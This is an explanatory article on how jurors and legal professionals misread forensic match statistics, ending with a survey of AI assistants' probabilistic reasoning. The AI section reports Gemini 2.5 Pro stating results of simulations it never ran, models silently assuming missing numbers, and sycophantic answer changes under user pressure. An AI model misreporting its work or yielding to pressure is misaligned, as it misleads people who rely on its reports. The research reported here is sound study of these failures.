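Most people give a match less weight than its statistics justify, but many also accept statements that exaggerate what it proves. Wording the same statistic differently can change how many people would convict. In one experiment, people who learned that a database search had found the suspect were less willing to convict him, but thought he was just as likely to be guilty.

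The evidence comes mostly from mock jurors, people who read or watch a summary of an invented case and then give a verdict or estimate the chance of guilt. They decide alone, usually in under an hour, and their verdicts don't send anyone to prison. Real jurors probably make similar mistakes with the numbers, but they may convict at different rates.

### Sensitivity, orthodoxy and coherence

A verdict can't show how well someone understood a match statistic, because people also differ in how much proof they require. Researchers therefore often ask participants for the odds of guilt before and after they hear the forensic evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the effective likelihood ratio, which is the strength the person gave the evidence. For example, if someone first thinks a defendant is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty (odds of 1 to 2), and afterwards three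 times as likely to be guilty as innocent (odds of 3 to 1), the effective likelihood ratio is 6, even if the expert reported a likelihood ratio of a million.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers using three main measures of comprehension:

- Sensitivity is giving more weight to stronger evidence.
- Orthodoxy is changing one's belief by the amount that Bayes' rule requires, so that the effective likelihood ratio equals the one the expert presented.
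- Coherence is responding logically, which includes avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy and not mistaking evidence for one side for evidence for the other.

A fourth term, consistency, means giving equal weight to equally strong evidence, such as a match probability of 1 in 100 and a likelihood ratio of 100. A juror who treats a likelihood ratio of 100 as 3 and a ratio of a million as 5 is sensitive, because the stronger evidence gets more weight, but far from orthodox, because both weights are much too low.

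### One case, three formats

In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) recruited 541 American adults online and gave them a written summary of a sexual assault case. Police suspected a man because someone had seen him near the victim's home. The victim could not identify him, he did not fit her first description of the attacker, and his alibi seemed credible. Participants first read that a laboratory comparison had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. They then reconsidered the case on the assumption that the comparison had incriminated him.

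Some participants read about DNA evidence and others about a shoeprint. The expert presented the evidence as either moderate or very strong, using one of three formats.

| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 1 million |
| Words | "moderate support" | "very strong support" |

After reading about the match, 24.1% of participants convicted when it was DNA and 9.9% when it was a shoeprint, although the expert used the same numbers for both. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* reports a similar result from 897 mock jurors, who convicted less often on a voice comparison than on fingerprints. People seem to combine the expert's number with their own opinion of the technique. If they do the same with face recognition, two readers could interpret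 the same figure very differently because one trusts the technology more.

The effect of format is less clear. Stronger evidence significantly raised the conviction rate only when the expert gave a match probability. Thompson and Newman write that the strength of DNA evidence affected verdicts in every format, but the test they report for each format combines DNA with shoeprints and does not show this.

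How participants recorded their answers made a large difference. About half estimated the chance of guilt on a scale with 17 steps, most of them about ten times apart in odds. The format had no significant effect on this scale. Participants moved up about two steps for very strong evidence and one for moderate evidence, so their effective likelihood ratios were roughly 100 and 10. The others typed their own odds, and their median effective ratio was only 1.5. Thompson and Newman suspect that ticking a box marked "999,999 chances in 1 million" is easier than thinking of such a number, but they accept that the scale might instead have led people to exaggerate.

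### Why a million can count as ten

The most consistent result in these experiments is that people undervalue the evidence. Nine of the papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed compared the likelihood ratio presented to participants with their effective ratio, which is the ratio implied by how much they changed their minds. In all but possibly one of these papers, the average effective ratio was weaker than the ratio presented. Groups given a ratio of a million often had a median effective ratio below ten. Participants undervalued the evidence whether its strength was expressed as a match probability, a likelihood ratio or in words.

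Real jurors' backgrounds may make little difference to how they interpret a match. *Statistics in the Jury Box* describes a mock robbery trial in which members of a jury pool heard that a DNA match would exclude more than 99.98% of white people. Some fell for well-known fallacies, but as a group they were not overwhelmed by the figure. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, by Nance and Morris, also found that jurors tended to undervalue a match.

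Part of the gap comes from how researchers ask the question. In several experiments, researchers asked participants for a probability between 0 and 100. Participants who answer in whole numbers from 1 to 99 can move at most from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, an effective ratio of 9,801. They therefore can't respond correctly to a ratio of a million.

Some of the caution is also reasonable, because an expert's figure usually covers only coincidence. Thompson and Newman asked each participant how likely an innocent man was to match by coincidence (*c*), because of a laboratory error (*e*) or because somebody had planted the evidence (*f*). They then calculated the weight that someone with those beliefs ought to give the match:

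*likelihood ratio* = 1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*c* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)*e*]

If the chance of coincidence is 1 in a million but the chances of an error and of planted evidence are each 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is about 500. By this standard, the participants who used the scale gave the DNA about the right weight. They still moved about a step and a half too little on the scale for the shoeprint, so they gave it roughly a thirtieth of the weight their own beliefs implied. Participants who typed in odds undervalued the evidence much more.

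A tiny match probability can also reassure people about risks it does not cover. The expert in the Kelly case said the figures ignored laboratory errors and planted evidence, but participants who read the stronger figures still thought both were less likely. This is one experiment, but the mistake is serious for a rare profile, where errors matter more than coincidence. Stating an error rate may not correct this mistake. When Nance and Morris told jurors about fairly large laboratory error rates, the information either had no clear effect or made them think guilt was more likely. That would make sense only if the jurors had previously imagined even higher error rates.

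People usually give bigger numbers more weight, but most experiments compared only two numbers that were far apart. Kristy Martire, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and her colleagues compared three. Their participants gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another experiment with five ratios, participants responded similarly to 5 and 55, and similarly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort evidence into two classes, with a boundary between 100 and 450. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

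Listeners will struggle with database searches if they hear every small match probability simply as strong evidence. In a search of a million innocent people, a match probability of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 coincidental matches, while a probability of one in a million produces about one. Most people can tell which of two figures is stronger when they see them together, but a mock juror usually sees only one. *Perceived strength of forensic scientists' reporting statements about source conclusions* reports that only 18% of people who compared two match probabilities thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger than 1 in 10 million.

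### What "strong support" means

Many forensic laboratories put the likelihood ratio into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends that an expert first assign a number and then choose the corresponding phrase from a scale. The first two columns below give a version of its scale from the review by Morrison and colleagues. The last two show what the lowest ratio in each band would mean in two very different cases.

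| Likelihood ratio | Wording | Chance of being the source, if even odds before | Chance, if one of ten million equally likely people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak support | 67% | 0.00002% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | 91% | 0.0001% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | 99% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | 99.99% | 0.1% |
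| 1 million or more | extremely strong support | 99.9999% | 9% |

Ratios between 0.5 and 2 count as no support for either side. The wording doesn't account for the prior odds, so in the burglary search, "extremely strong support" would be correct even for a man with only a 10% chance of being the source.

Listeners interpret the same phrase differently because ordinary English does not tie these phrases to numerical bands. The word "strong" has no natural boundary at 1,000, and other organisations use different boundaries or different words. A British scale uses "weak or limited" for ratios from 1 to 10. A listener without the scale has to guess what the expert means, and the guess depends on the type of evidence. In the Kelly case, participants gave the same verbal descriptions more weight when they referred to DNA than to a shoeprint.

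When evidence is weak, describing its strength in words can shift people's beliefs in the wrong direction. Martire and her colleagues gave mock jurors a shoeprint report that offered "weak or limited" support for the prosecution. The evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which should make guilt somewhat more likely, but the typical participant thought guilt was less likely after reading the report. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect. In a later experiment, Martire's group compared four ways of presenting weak evidence.

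| Presentation of weak evidence for the prosecution | Participants who moved towards innocence |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Words with the complete scale | 32% |
| Number alone | 13% |

One possible explanation is that jurors expect forensic evidence to be powerful, so they take "weak support" to mean that the laboratory looked for proof and failed to find it. The reversal did not occur when the weak evidence favoured the defence.

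Martire's group found the effect in three experiments, all with shoeprints. Other researchers have seen it on a smaller scale. Thompson and Newman did not test evidence described as weak, but about 10% of participants who read moderate evidence against Kelly became less convinced of his guilt, compared with about 4% of those who read very strong evidence. A few such responses may come from people who were not paying attention.

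### How common is the prosecutor's fallacy?

How often lay people are found to commit the fallacy depends on how researchers test for it. Some check whether a participant's own estimate is the one the fallacy would produce. Others show participants a fallacious statement and ask whether it is correct. The rates below are from the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, and the results for Kelly's case are from the original paper.

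| Method | Participants | Evidence they heard | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimates | Former jurors and jury-pool members | Match probability | 2% |
| Own estimates | Former jurors and jury-pool members | Likelihood ratio | 8% |
| Own estimates | General public | Likelihood ratio | 13–17% |
| Judging statements | Criminal-justice professionals | Match probability | 15% |
| Judging statements | Forensic-medicine students | Match probability | 69% |
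| Judging statements | American adults (the Kelly case) | Words | 16–18% |
| Judging statements | American adults (the Kelly case) | Match probability | 57–75% |
| Judging statements | American adults (the Kelly case) | Likelihood ratio | 62–91% |

The higher rates probably exaggerate the problem. In the Kelly case, people tended to accept whichever statement sounded most like what the expert had said. Those who heard a likelihood ratio usually accepted that the DNA was a million times more likely to have come from Kelly than from a random person. Those who heard a match probability more often accepted that there was a one-in-a-million chance that it came from anyone else. Both groups may have been agreeing with familiar words without noticing the change in meaning.

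The first of those statements is also ambiguous, because "a random person" could mean one particular stranger or everybody else. In the burglary, before any search, the man who matched had only a 9% chance of being the source, but he was a million times more likely to be the source than any particular stranger. Taking the phrase to mean one stranger would therefore be a much smaller mistake than taking it to mean everybody else.

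The lower rates may be underestimates because this method counts only people whose answer exactly matches the number the fallacy would produce. It misses anyone who was misled and then adjusted the number a little. It also can't detect the fallacy in people who started from even odds, because the fallacy and Bayes' rule then give the same answer.

The opposite mistake was also common. Almost half the participants in the Kelly case agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people or shoes could have left the trace. Participants' verdicts varied with the mistakes they accepted.

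| Statements accepted as correct | Share of participants | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's kind only | 35% | 32% |
| Defence kind only | 18% | 3% |
| Both kinds | 28% | 5% |
| Neither | 12% | 15% |

These differences don't prove that the fallacies caused the verdicts. Participants who already thought Kelly guilty may have been more willing to accept a statement that made the evidence sound conclusive. More than a quarter of participants accepted both kinds of statement, even though one implies that the match is nearly decisive and the other that it is nearly worthless.

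Legal training offers limited protection against misreading match statistics. Jan de Keijser and Henk Elffers, whose method Thompson and Newman borrowed, gave invented forensic reports to Dutch criminal judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals. The judges and lawyers understood likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because they committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The forensic professionals did much better but still made many mistakes.

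People in both studies also overestimated how well they understood. The Dutch participants rated their understanding highly, and the American mock jurors rated theirs 6 out of 7 on average. Asking readers whether they understood a match report is therefore a poor way to check that they did.

### Why no format has won

Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show the best way to present a likelihood ratio. In all three formats, people responded to stronger evidence but undervalued it, so sensitivity and orthodoxy do not favour any format. The results on coherence suggest a trade-off. People given numbers were less likely to treat weak evidence as pointing the opposite way, while people given words seemed less likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy. But the advantage of words may come from how researchers tested for the fallacy. In a 2021 experiment led by Agnes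 Bali, 84% of participants who had heard only words failed to recognise it, compared with fewer than 20% for each statement in the Kelly case.

The experiments also differ too much to combine easily. Only one of the 17 papers was designed to answer the reviewers' question. In seven, participants judged guilt rather than the source of the trace, so a juror who understood the number perfectly could seem to undervalue it by allowing for an innocent explanation. In some, the "before" and "after" estimates came from different people. Almost all used written evidence, and none tested jurors deliberating in groups. None tested likelihood ratios expressed entirely in words, such as "much more probable if he is the source than if he is not".

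A natural remedy is to explain what a likelihood ratio means. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) is the one paper designed to test this. Participants watched video testimony about a voice recording, in which an expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained how to combine the ratio with their prior odds.

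| Result, leaving out cases where even prior odds make it ambiguous | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated by the correct amount | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy would produce | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not consider either difference convincing evidence that the explanation helped. The explanation's first example used prior odds of 1 to 1, which may have encouraged the prosecutor's fallacy. The explanation also used a ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case, so participants had to apply the method to a new number. A better explanation might help, but it would have to help much more for most people to answer correctly.

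Giving people a chart that does the calculation for them has not clearly helped either. In one experiment with former jurors and jury-pool members, a ratio of 25 produced median effective ratios of 4.5 to 9.0 without a chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with one. In a later experiment with a far larger ratio, the median effective ratio was 7.0 with or without a chart. People may have understood the chart but not wanted to follow it. In the video experiment, participants who thought better of the expert and the method gave the evidence more weight, which is a sensible way to treat testimony.

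### Bringing other people to mind

The review covered only experiments that presented numerical likelihood ratios, so it left out some of the largest effects of wording. These effects come from statements that make listeners think about other people who would match.

*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) reports an early experiment that tested undergraduates with two versions of a criminal case. In one, an expert said there was a 2% chance that the defendant's hair would be indistinguishable from the culprit's if he were innocent. In the other, the expert said that 2% of people had such hair, or 20,000 people in a city of a million. The undergraduates found the second version much less incriminating.

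Jonathan Koehler later found the same pattern with DNA. He gave mock jurors cases that were identical apart from the sentence describing the match, according to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998). One group read that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching if he was not the source. Another group read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match. Times Higher Education reports that 56% of jurors given the probability thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of those given the frequency.

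Both statements imply a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A juror would need to start from odds of about 1 to 10 to finish 99% sure that the suspect is the source. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) reports that more than a third of the jurors who read the second statement finished 99% sure that he was not the source. That would require starting odds of about 1 to 100,000, so a single sentence had the same effect as making the other evidence 10,000 times weaker.

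Koehler's first sentence gives a probability for one person, while his second gives a frequency among many people. He also tested a frequency for one person and a percentage of many people, and both had effects between those of the original two sentences. The size of the effect seems to depend on how rare the profile is. Lincoln, Southerland and Jarrett-Luck replicated the basic result in *The persuasive powers of DNA*, with 200 university students and a murder case.

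The frequency wording may improve understanding as well as reduce convictions. Koehler asked jurors how many other people would match in a city of 500,000. The correct answer, about 500, was given by 60.7% of jurors who saw frequencies and 42.1% of those who saw probabilities. But fewer convictions are not always better. If the other evidence is strong, dwelling on 500 other people who might match could encourage the defence fallacy.

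### Counting instead of calculating

Lindsey and colleagues wanted people to combine the match with the base rate correctly, not just find it more or less persuasive. They used natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one population, such as "10 in 10 million". These counts already include the base rate.

In one illustration, ten people in a population of ten million have a certain DNA profile. Suppose a laboratory would match all ten and would also wrongly match 0.3% of everybody else, a deliberately high error rate. The errors add about 30,000 people, for a total of 30,010 matches. The chance that someone who matches really has the profile is therefore 10 in 30,010, or about 0.03%, and only one of the 30,010 is the source of the DNA.

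With probabilities, the first of those answers requires this calculation:

(0.000001 × 1) / (0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0.003) ≈ 0.0003

The result is the same, but the reader has to know the formula and keep track of several tiny decimals.

Lindsey and colleagues gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany two realistic rape case files. Each person read one file with statistics given as probabilities and the other with statistics given as natural frequencies. They estimated the chance that someone who matched had the profile and the chance that such a person was the source, then gave a verdict.

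| Participants | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Law students | one student | about 40–50% |
| Jurists | a few | about 70–75% |

Participants made these mistakes despite spending an average of 95 minutes on the files, and bonuses for correct answers made no difference. With probabilities, the most common response was to subtract the profile's frequency from 100%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Half of the participants had seen the natural frequencies just before the probabilities, but this did not help them. They could read the answer from the counts without learning a method they could use elsewhere.

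Verdicts changed too. The proportion of guilty verdicts was 50% to 100% higher with probabilities than with natural frequencies in every condition.

The answers scored as correct in the experiment assume that everyone in the population is equally likely to be the source. That assumption is reasonable for a question about "someone" who matches, but the victim had also identified one of the two defendants, which should have considerably raised the probability that he was the source. Natural frequencies are easy to use because whoever writes them has already chosen the population, and with it the prior odds. If that population is too large, or was chosen without considering important evidence, readers will understand the counts and still reach the wrong conclusion about the case.

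The advantage of natural frequencies is well supported outside the courtroom. *Medicine. Communicating statistical information* (Hoffrage and colleagues, 2000) describes uses in medicine, law and education. Some psychologists argue that the layout of the information helps people and that counts are not essential. Lindsey and colleagues reply that natural frequencies provide exactly this helpful layout. For DNA matches, though, the result described here comes from one experiment, with only 27 professionals.

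### Do people care that a search found the suspect?

The two German case files also differed in how the police had found the defendant. In one, the victim identified him first and his DNA then matched. In the other, a database search found him, and there was little other reason to suspect him. The rate of guilty verdicts was 53% in the first case and 48% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The victim's identification should have made a much larger difference, even though she was not absolutely sure in either case. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that people may be as ready to convict on a database match alone as on a match that confirms an eyewitness.

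In *Trawling Genetic Databases* (Scurich and John, 2011), mock jurors were less likely to convict when the match came from a database search than when it confirmed an existing suspicion. But both groups gave similar estimates of the probability of guilt.

Scurich and John attribute this to the Wells effect, a reluctance to base a verdict on a statistic alone (what lawyers call a naked statistic). Suppose one company owns 80% of the buses in a town and an unidentified bus hits a pedestrian. People may accept an 80% chance that the company's bus was responsible but still refuse to hold the company liable, because the figure isn't specific to that accident. Jurors may feel the same way about a match presented without a story connecting the defendant to the crime.

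Whether the jurors reacted correctly depends on the other evidence. If there was less of it in the database case, guilt was less probable, so jurors were right to convict less often, but their estimates should have fallen too. If the other evidence was equally strong, neither convictions nor estimates should have fallen, because a search does not weaken a match. The two experiments also don't show whether people distinguish a search of 1,000 people from a search of ten million.

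People can do the relevant arithmetic when asked. In a small test, Lindsey and colleagues gave 20 university students the database case, with a profile shared by one person in a million and a database of 500,000 people. Nineteen correctly multiplied these to get 0.5, the average number of coincidental matches if the source is not in the database. Fewer could then work out the chance that the defendant was the source, with 60% succeeding when given natural frequencies. Knowing which question the multiplication answers is harder than doing it, as the long dispute among statisticians showed.

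An expert's explanation can make jurors more or less likely to convict. In a second experiment, Scurich and John gave mock jurors the arguments from that dispute. The frequentist argument, that a search weakens the match as evidence, reduced convictions, while the Bayesian argument, that it does not, increased them and reduced the Wells effect. Jurors who hear only that the search did not weaken the match could become more willing to convict even when there is little other evidence.

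## How well do today's AI assistants handle base rates and uncertainty?

Recent language models, the programs behind AI assistants, can usually calculate the right probability when they have every number and can work through the problem before answering. They are much worse at pointing out that a number is missing, and readers tend to trust their answers too much. No published experiment appears to have tested how assistants report database matches when researchers vary the size of the database. The closest evidence comes from probability puzzles, mock trials and quizzes, often with models that their developers have since replaced.

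### When the prompt supplies every number

According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models do better on related tests. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) checked whether GPT-5's estimates obeyed basic rules of probability, such as never rating two things together as more likely than either one alone. Its estimates were more consistent than those of untrained people.

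A model may answer a famous base-rate puzzle correctly from memory. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the best-known one, in which only about 7% of women who test positive at a routine breast cancer screening have the disease. This problem probably appears many times in the model's training data.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models on invented problems, so memorised answers don't help. Each problem has eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the information needed to work out how likely each result is. The model chooses an experiment, receives the result and updates the probability of every class, repeating this up to six times. The calculation is the same as in the burglary example, but with eight possible sources and several pieces of evidence.

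To score the answers, Filbry and colleagues compared them with the correct posterior probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*divergence* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the correct probability of class *i* and *q*ᵢ is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two are equal for every class, and it grows quickly when the model gives a likely class a probability near zero. In the burglary search, the man who matched had a 10% chance of being the source. An assistant that put that chance at 9% would have a divergence of 0.0006, and one that put it at 99% would have a divergence of 3.8.

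| Problem | How the model answered | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution exists | Immediately | Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models, Qwen 3.6 | Large errors after a few experiments |
| Exact solution exists | After reasoning | Two Gemma 4 models, Qwen 3.6 | Almost exact |
| Needs simulation | After reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large errors |
| Needs simulation | After reasoning and running code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost exact |

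When the newer models answered without first generating intermediate reasoning steps, they often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. An assistant that made this mistake with a face search would name the best candidate but misstate the strength of the evidence. With reasoning, the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. On the problems that needed simulation, Gemini sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run, and a reader without statistical training would be unlikely to notice.

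Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other models are small ones that anyone can download, so the strongest current assistants probably do at least as well. The good scores are hard to attribute to memorization because the problems used invented names. But Filbry and colleagues did not test the same problems in familiar wording, so we can't tell from their results how much a textbook setting helps.

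They also found that a model's probabilities may be inconsistent across conversations. For example, a film cannot be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke such rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and one of the Gemma 4 models in one case out of 30. Two detectives who ask the same assistant about the same match could therefore get contradictory answers.

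The order of questions can matter even within one conversation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced, a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital. One is a doctor, the other is a nurse, and one of them recently performed surgery. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, before and after learning who performed the surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

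Both models came close to what Bayes' rule required, given their own estimates. They almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which means that whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor. When Claude estimated those shares first, it gave the correct answer of 100% in all 210 trials. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%, which contradicts its own estimate of 0%. Estimating the shares first seems to have made Claude's answers consistent with them.

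The two models also harshly judged the competence and morals of a person who used the same base rates. Those base rates concerned men and women in different professions, so the models may not react this way to a neutral base rate, such as the number of people in a city. The reaction could matter if a user's prior odds depended on a suspect's age or sex.

### When a number is missing

*QuestBench* (2025) illustrates missing information with an arithmetic problem: Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? Nobody can answer without knowing how many she started with, so the right response is to ask.

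A missing number is harder to spot when the question sounds complete. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ambiguity. A careful reader can find the competing meanings in an ambiguous question, but a question that lacks a fact may show no sign of it. A model can then answer confidently by assuming a value without saying so.

Questions about matches are often of this kind. Suppose a detective writes that a database search has matched a man to a one-in-a-million DNA profile, and asks how likely the man is to be the source. The answer depends on how many people outside the database could also be the source. The results below assume that everyone was equally likely to be the source before the search.

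| What the assistant assumes | Chance that he is the source |
|---|---|
| 9 million untested people could be the source | 10% |
| 1 million could | 50% |
| 100,000 could | 91% |
| He was as likely as not to be the source before the search | 99.9999% |

The last row is the prosecutor's fallacy. An assistant could commit it even with correct arithmetic, by assuming even prior odds without saying so. The excellent scores on fictional proteins don't rule out this error, because those prompts always stated the prior probabilities.

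Models do poorly when a request leaves out information they need. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave incomplete requests to research agents, which are assistants that search for sources and write up what they find. An AI model labeled each response as showing no awareness of the gap, stating an assumption, or asking the user, so individual labels may be wrong. Every agent tested most often showed no awareness of the gap. When an agent did acknowledge the gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on, which did not reliably improve the answer.

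Reasoning solves the arithmetic but does not seem to solve this problem. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on incomplete mathematics problems and found that they relied too much on further thinking and struggled to ask for the missing information. A model cannot work out by reasoning how many people's records a police force searched. These tests did not use forensic matches, but there is little reason to expect a match to be easier, since even experienced lawyers and judges have overlooked the prior odds.

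### A firearms match before an AI juror

In the experiment closest to a forensic match, *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to act as a juror in an invented case that researchers had earlier given to people. In the case, a masked man fired a 9-millimetre bullet into the floor during an attempted robbery. Two days later, police found a 9-millimetre handgun when they stopped the defendant in a routine traffic check. A firearms examiner compared the gun with the bullet.

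The examiner's conclusion came in seven versions. In half the trials, a defence lawyer then challenged the examiner about the method's subjectivity and the examiner's claim never to make mistakes. Half the trials also included material from a 2016 report in which scientific advisers to the US president criticised firearms comparison and said false matches might occur in as many as 1 in 46 cases. GPT-4o gave 5,600 responses in all. The table shows its results for five of the seven versions, next to those for human mock jurors from the earlier study, by Garrett and colleagues (2020).

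| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o: guilty verdicts | People: guilty verdicts | GPT-4o: average chance he fired the gun | People: average chance he fired the gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.3% | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Match, "more likely than not" | 10% | 60% | 61% | 70% |
| Match, with no qualification | 12% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Match, in the US Justice Department's wording | 19% | 62% | 63% | 69% |

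GPT-4o's probabilities were close to people's, but it convicted far less often, so its standard of proof seems to have been higher. The scientific report reduced its convictions from 524 of 2,800 trials to 1 of 2,800, and the cross-examination reduced them from 521 to 4.

Pompedda and colleagues regard the greater caution as an advantage. It may be, but the case has no correct answer to compare with, and a juror who ignored all forensic evidence would also acquit nearly everyone. The report may also not account for all of the change, because only the prompt that included it told GPT-4o that it was an expert juror. In a separate quiz of 90 true-or-false questions about the report, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without the report, which is close to guessing, and 93.3% with it. GPT-4o therefore probably lacked the relevant information or could not use it without the report.

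If the right gun always matches and a wrong one matches in at most 1 of 46 cases, a match has a likelihood ratio of at least 46. GPT-4o gave a probability of 40% after an inconclusive comparison, which is a rough guide to its prior. A ratio of 46 would raise that to 97%, but GPT-4o's average after an unqualified match was only 62%, an effective ratio of about 2.5. The corresponding ratio for people is about 3.7. Part of GPT-4o's caution is reasonable, because its averages include the trials with the cross-examination and the critical report.

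But the 40% looks much too high. Apart from the comparison, the only evidence was that the defendant had a common type of gun two days after the robbery. If 10,000 people in the area had such a gun, and each was equally likely to be the robber, the prior would be 1 in 10,000, and a ratio of 46 would raise it to about 0.5%. GPT-4o may have started with far too high a probability and then adjusted it too little, and a test that scored only its verdicts would not detect either mistake.

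The experiment used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and stated neither a match probability nor a pool size. It shows that added knowledge can change how a model treats a match, but not whether a model would treat a match from a pool of 1,000 people differently from one found among ten million. The protein problems suggest that a current assistant could work out the burglary answer from a full set of numbers, but they don't test whether it would choose the right calculation from a police report. That choice could be difficult because the text used to train assistants probably includes both the 1996 advice to multiply by the size of the database and the papers that reject it.

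Other mock-trial experiments show that irrelevant details can change a model's judgement. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Reversing the two passages clearly changed GPT-4o's ratings of guilt and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Instructions that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably help. An assistant with this weakness might rate a suspect differently depending on whether a file listed the DNA match or the alibi first.

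In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. Because the prompts assigned those identities, the results are better evidence of how models role-play than of how an assistant would normally report a match.

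### When the user insists

Suppose the assistant correctly says that the man from the burglary search has a 10% chance of being the source, and the detective replies that the match proves he did it. If the assistant changes its answer to please the detective, it is being sycophantic. But not every change of answer is sycophantic, because a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) therefore assesses sycophancy against Bayesian updating, which allows for some change.

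If the detective has seen other evidence, the detective might be, say, twice as likely to insist when the man is the source as when he is not. That would justify raising the probability from 10% to 18%. To justify 99%, the detective would have to be about 900 times as likely to insist when the man is the source. If the detective knows only about the match, insisting adds no evidence, since the 10% already takes the match into account.

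The firearms experiment and the Polish cases did not include a user who argued back. GPT-4o changed its verdict in response to the cross-examination, but the cross-examination contained real criticisms of the method, so the change was not necessarily a mistake. A fair test of sycophancy would have the user repeat a conclusion forcefully without adding information.

### Is a model's stated confidence informative?

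An assistant can report both the chance that the matched person is the source and the chance that its own answer is correct. For example, it might calculate a 10% chance that the person is the source and be 95% confident that it calculated correctly. A hurried reader could easily mistake the 95% for the strength of the case. Most research on model confidence concerns the chance that the model's answer is correct, usually for questions with known answers.

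Evidence is mixed on whether AI models' stated confidence is calibrated, and the results depend heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 0.98, while one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

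An AI model's stated confidence can be useless on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age from writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident on average than others, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had answered. The task is unusual, but a user with an unusual forensic question could run into the same problem.

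Weak models can be overconfident. On a hard test with ten options per question, the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) were right 16–29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. How a model is asked to express its confidence also matters. When *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model questions it should have been unsure about, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), whose tests included Bayesian problems, found that reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates.

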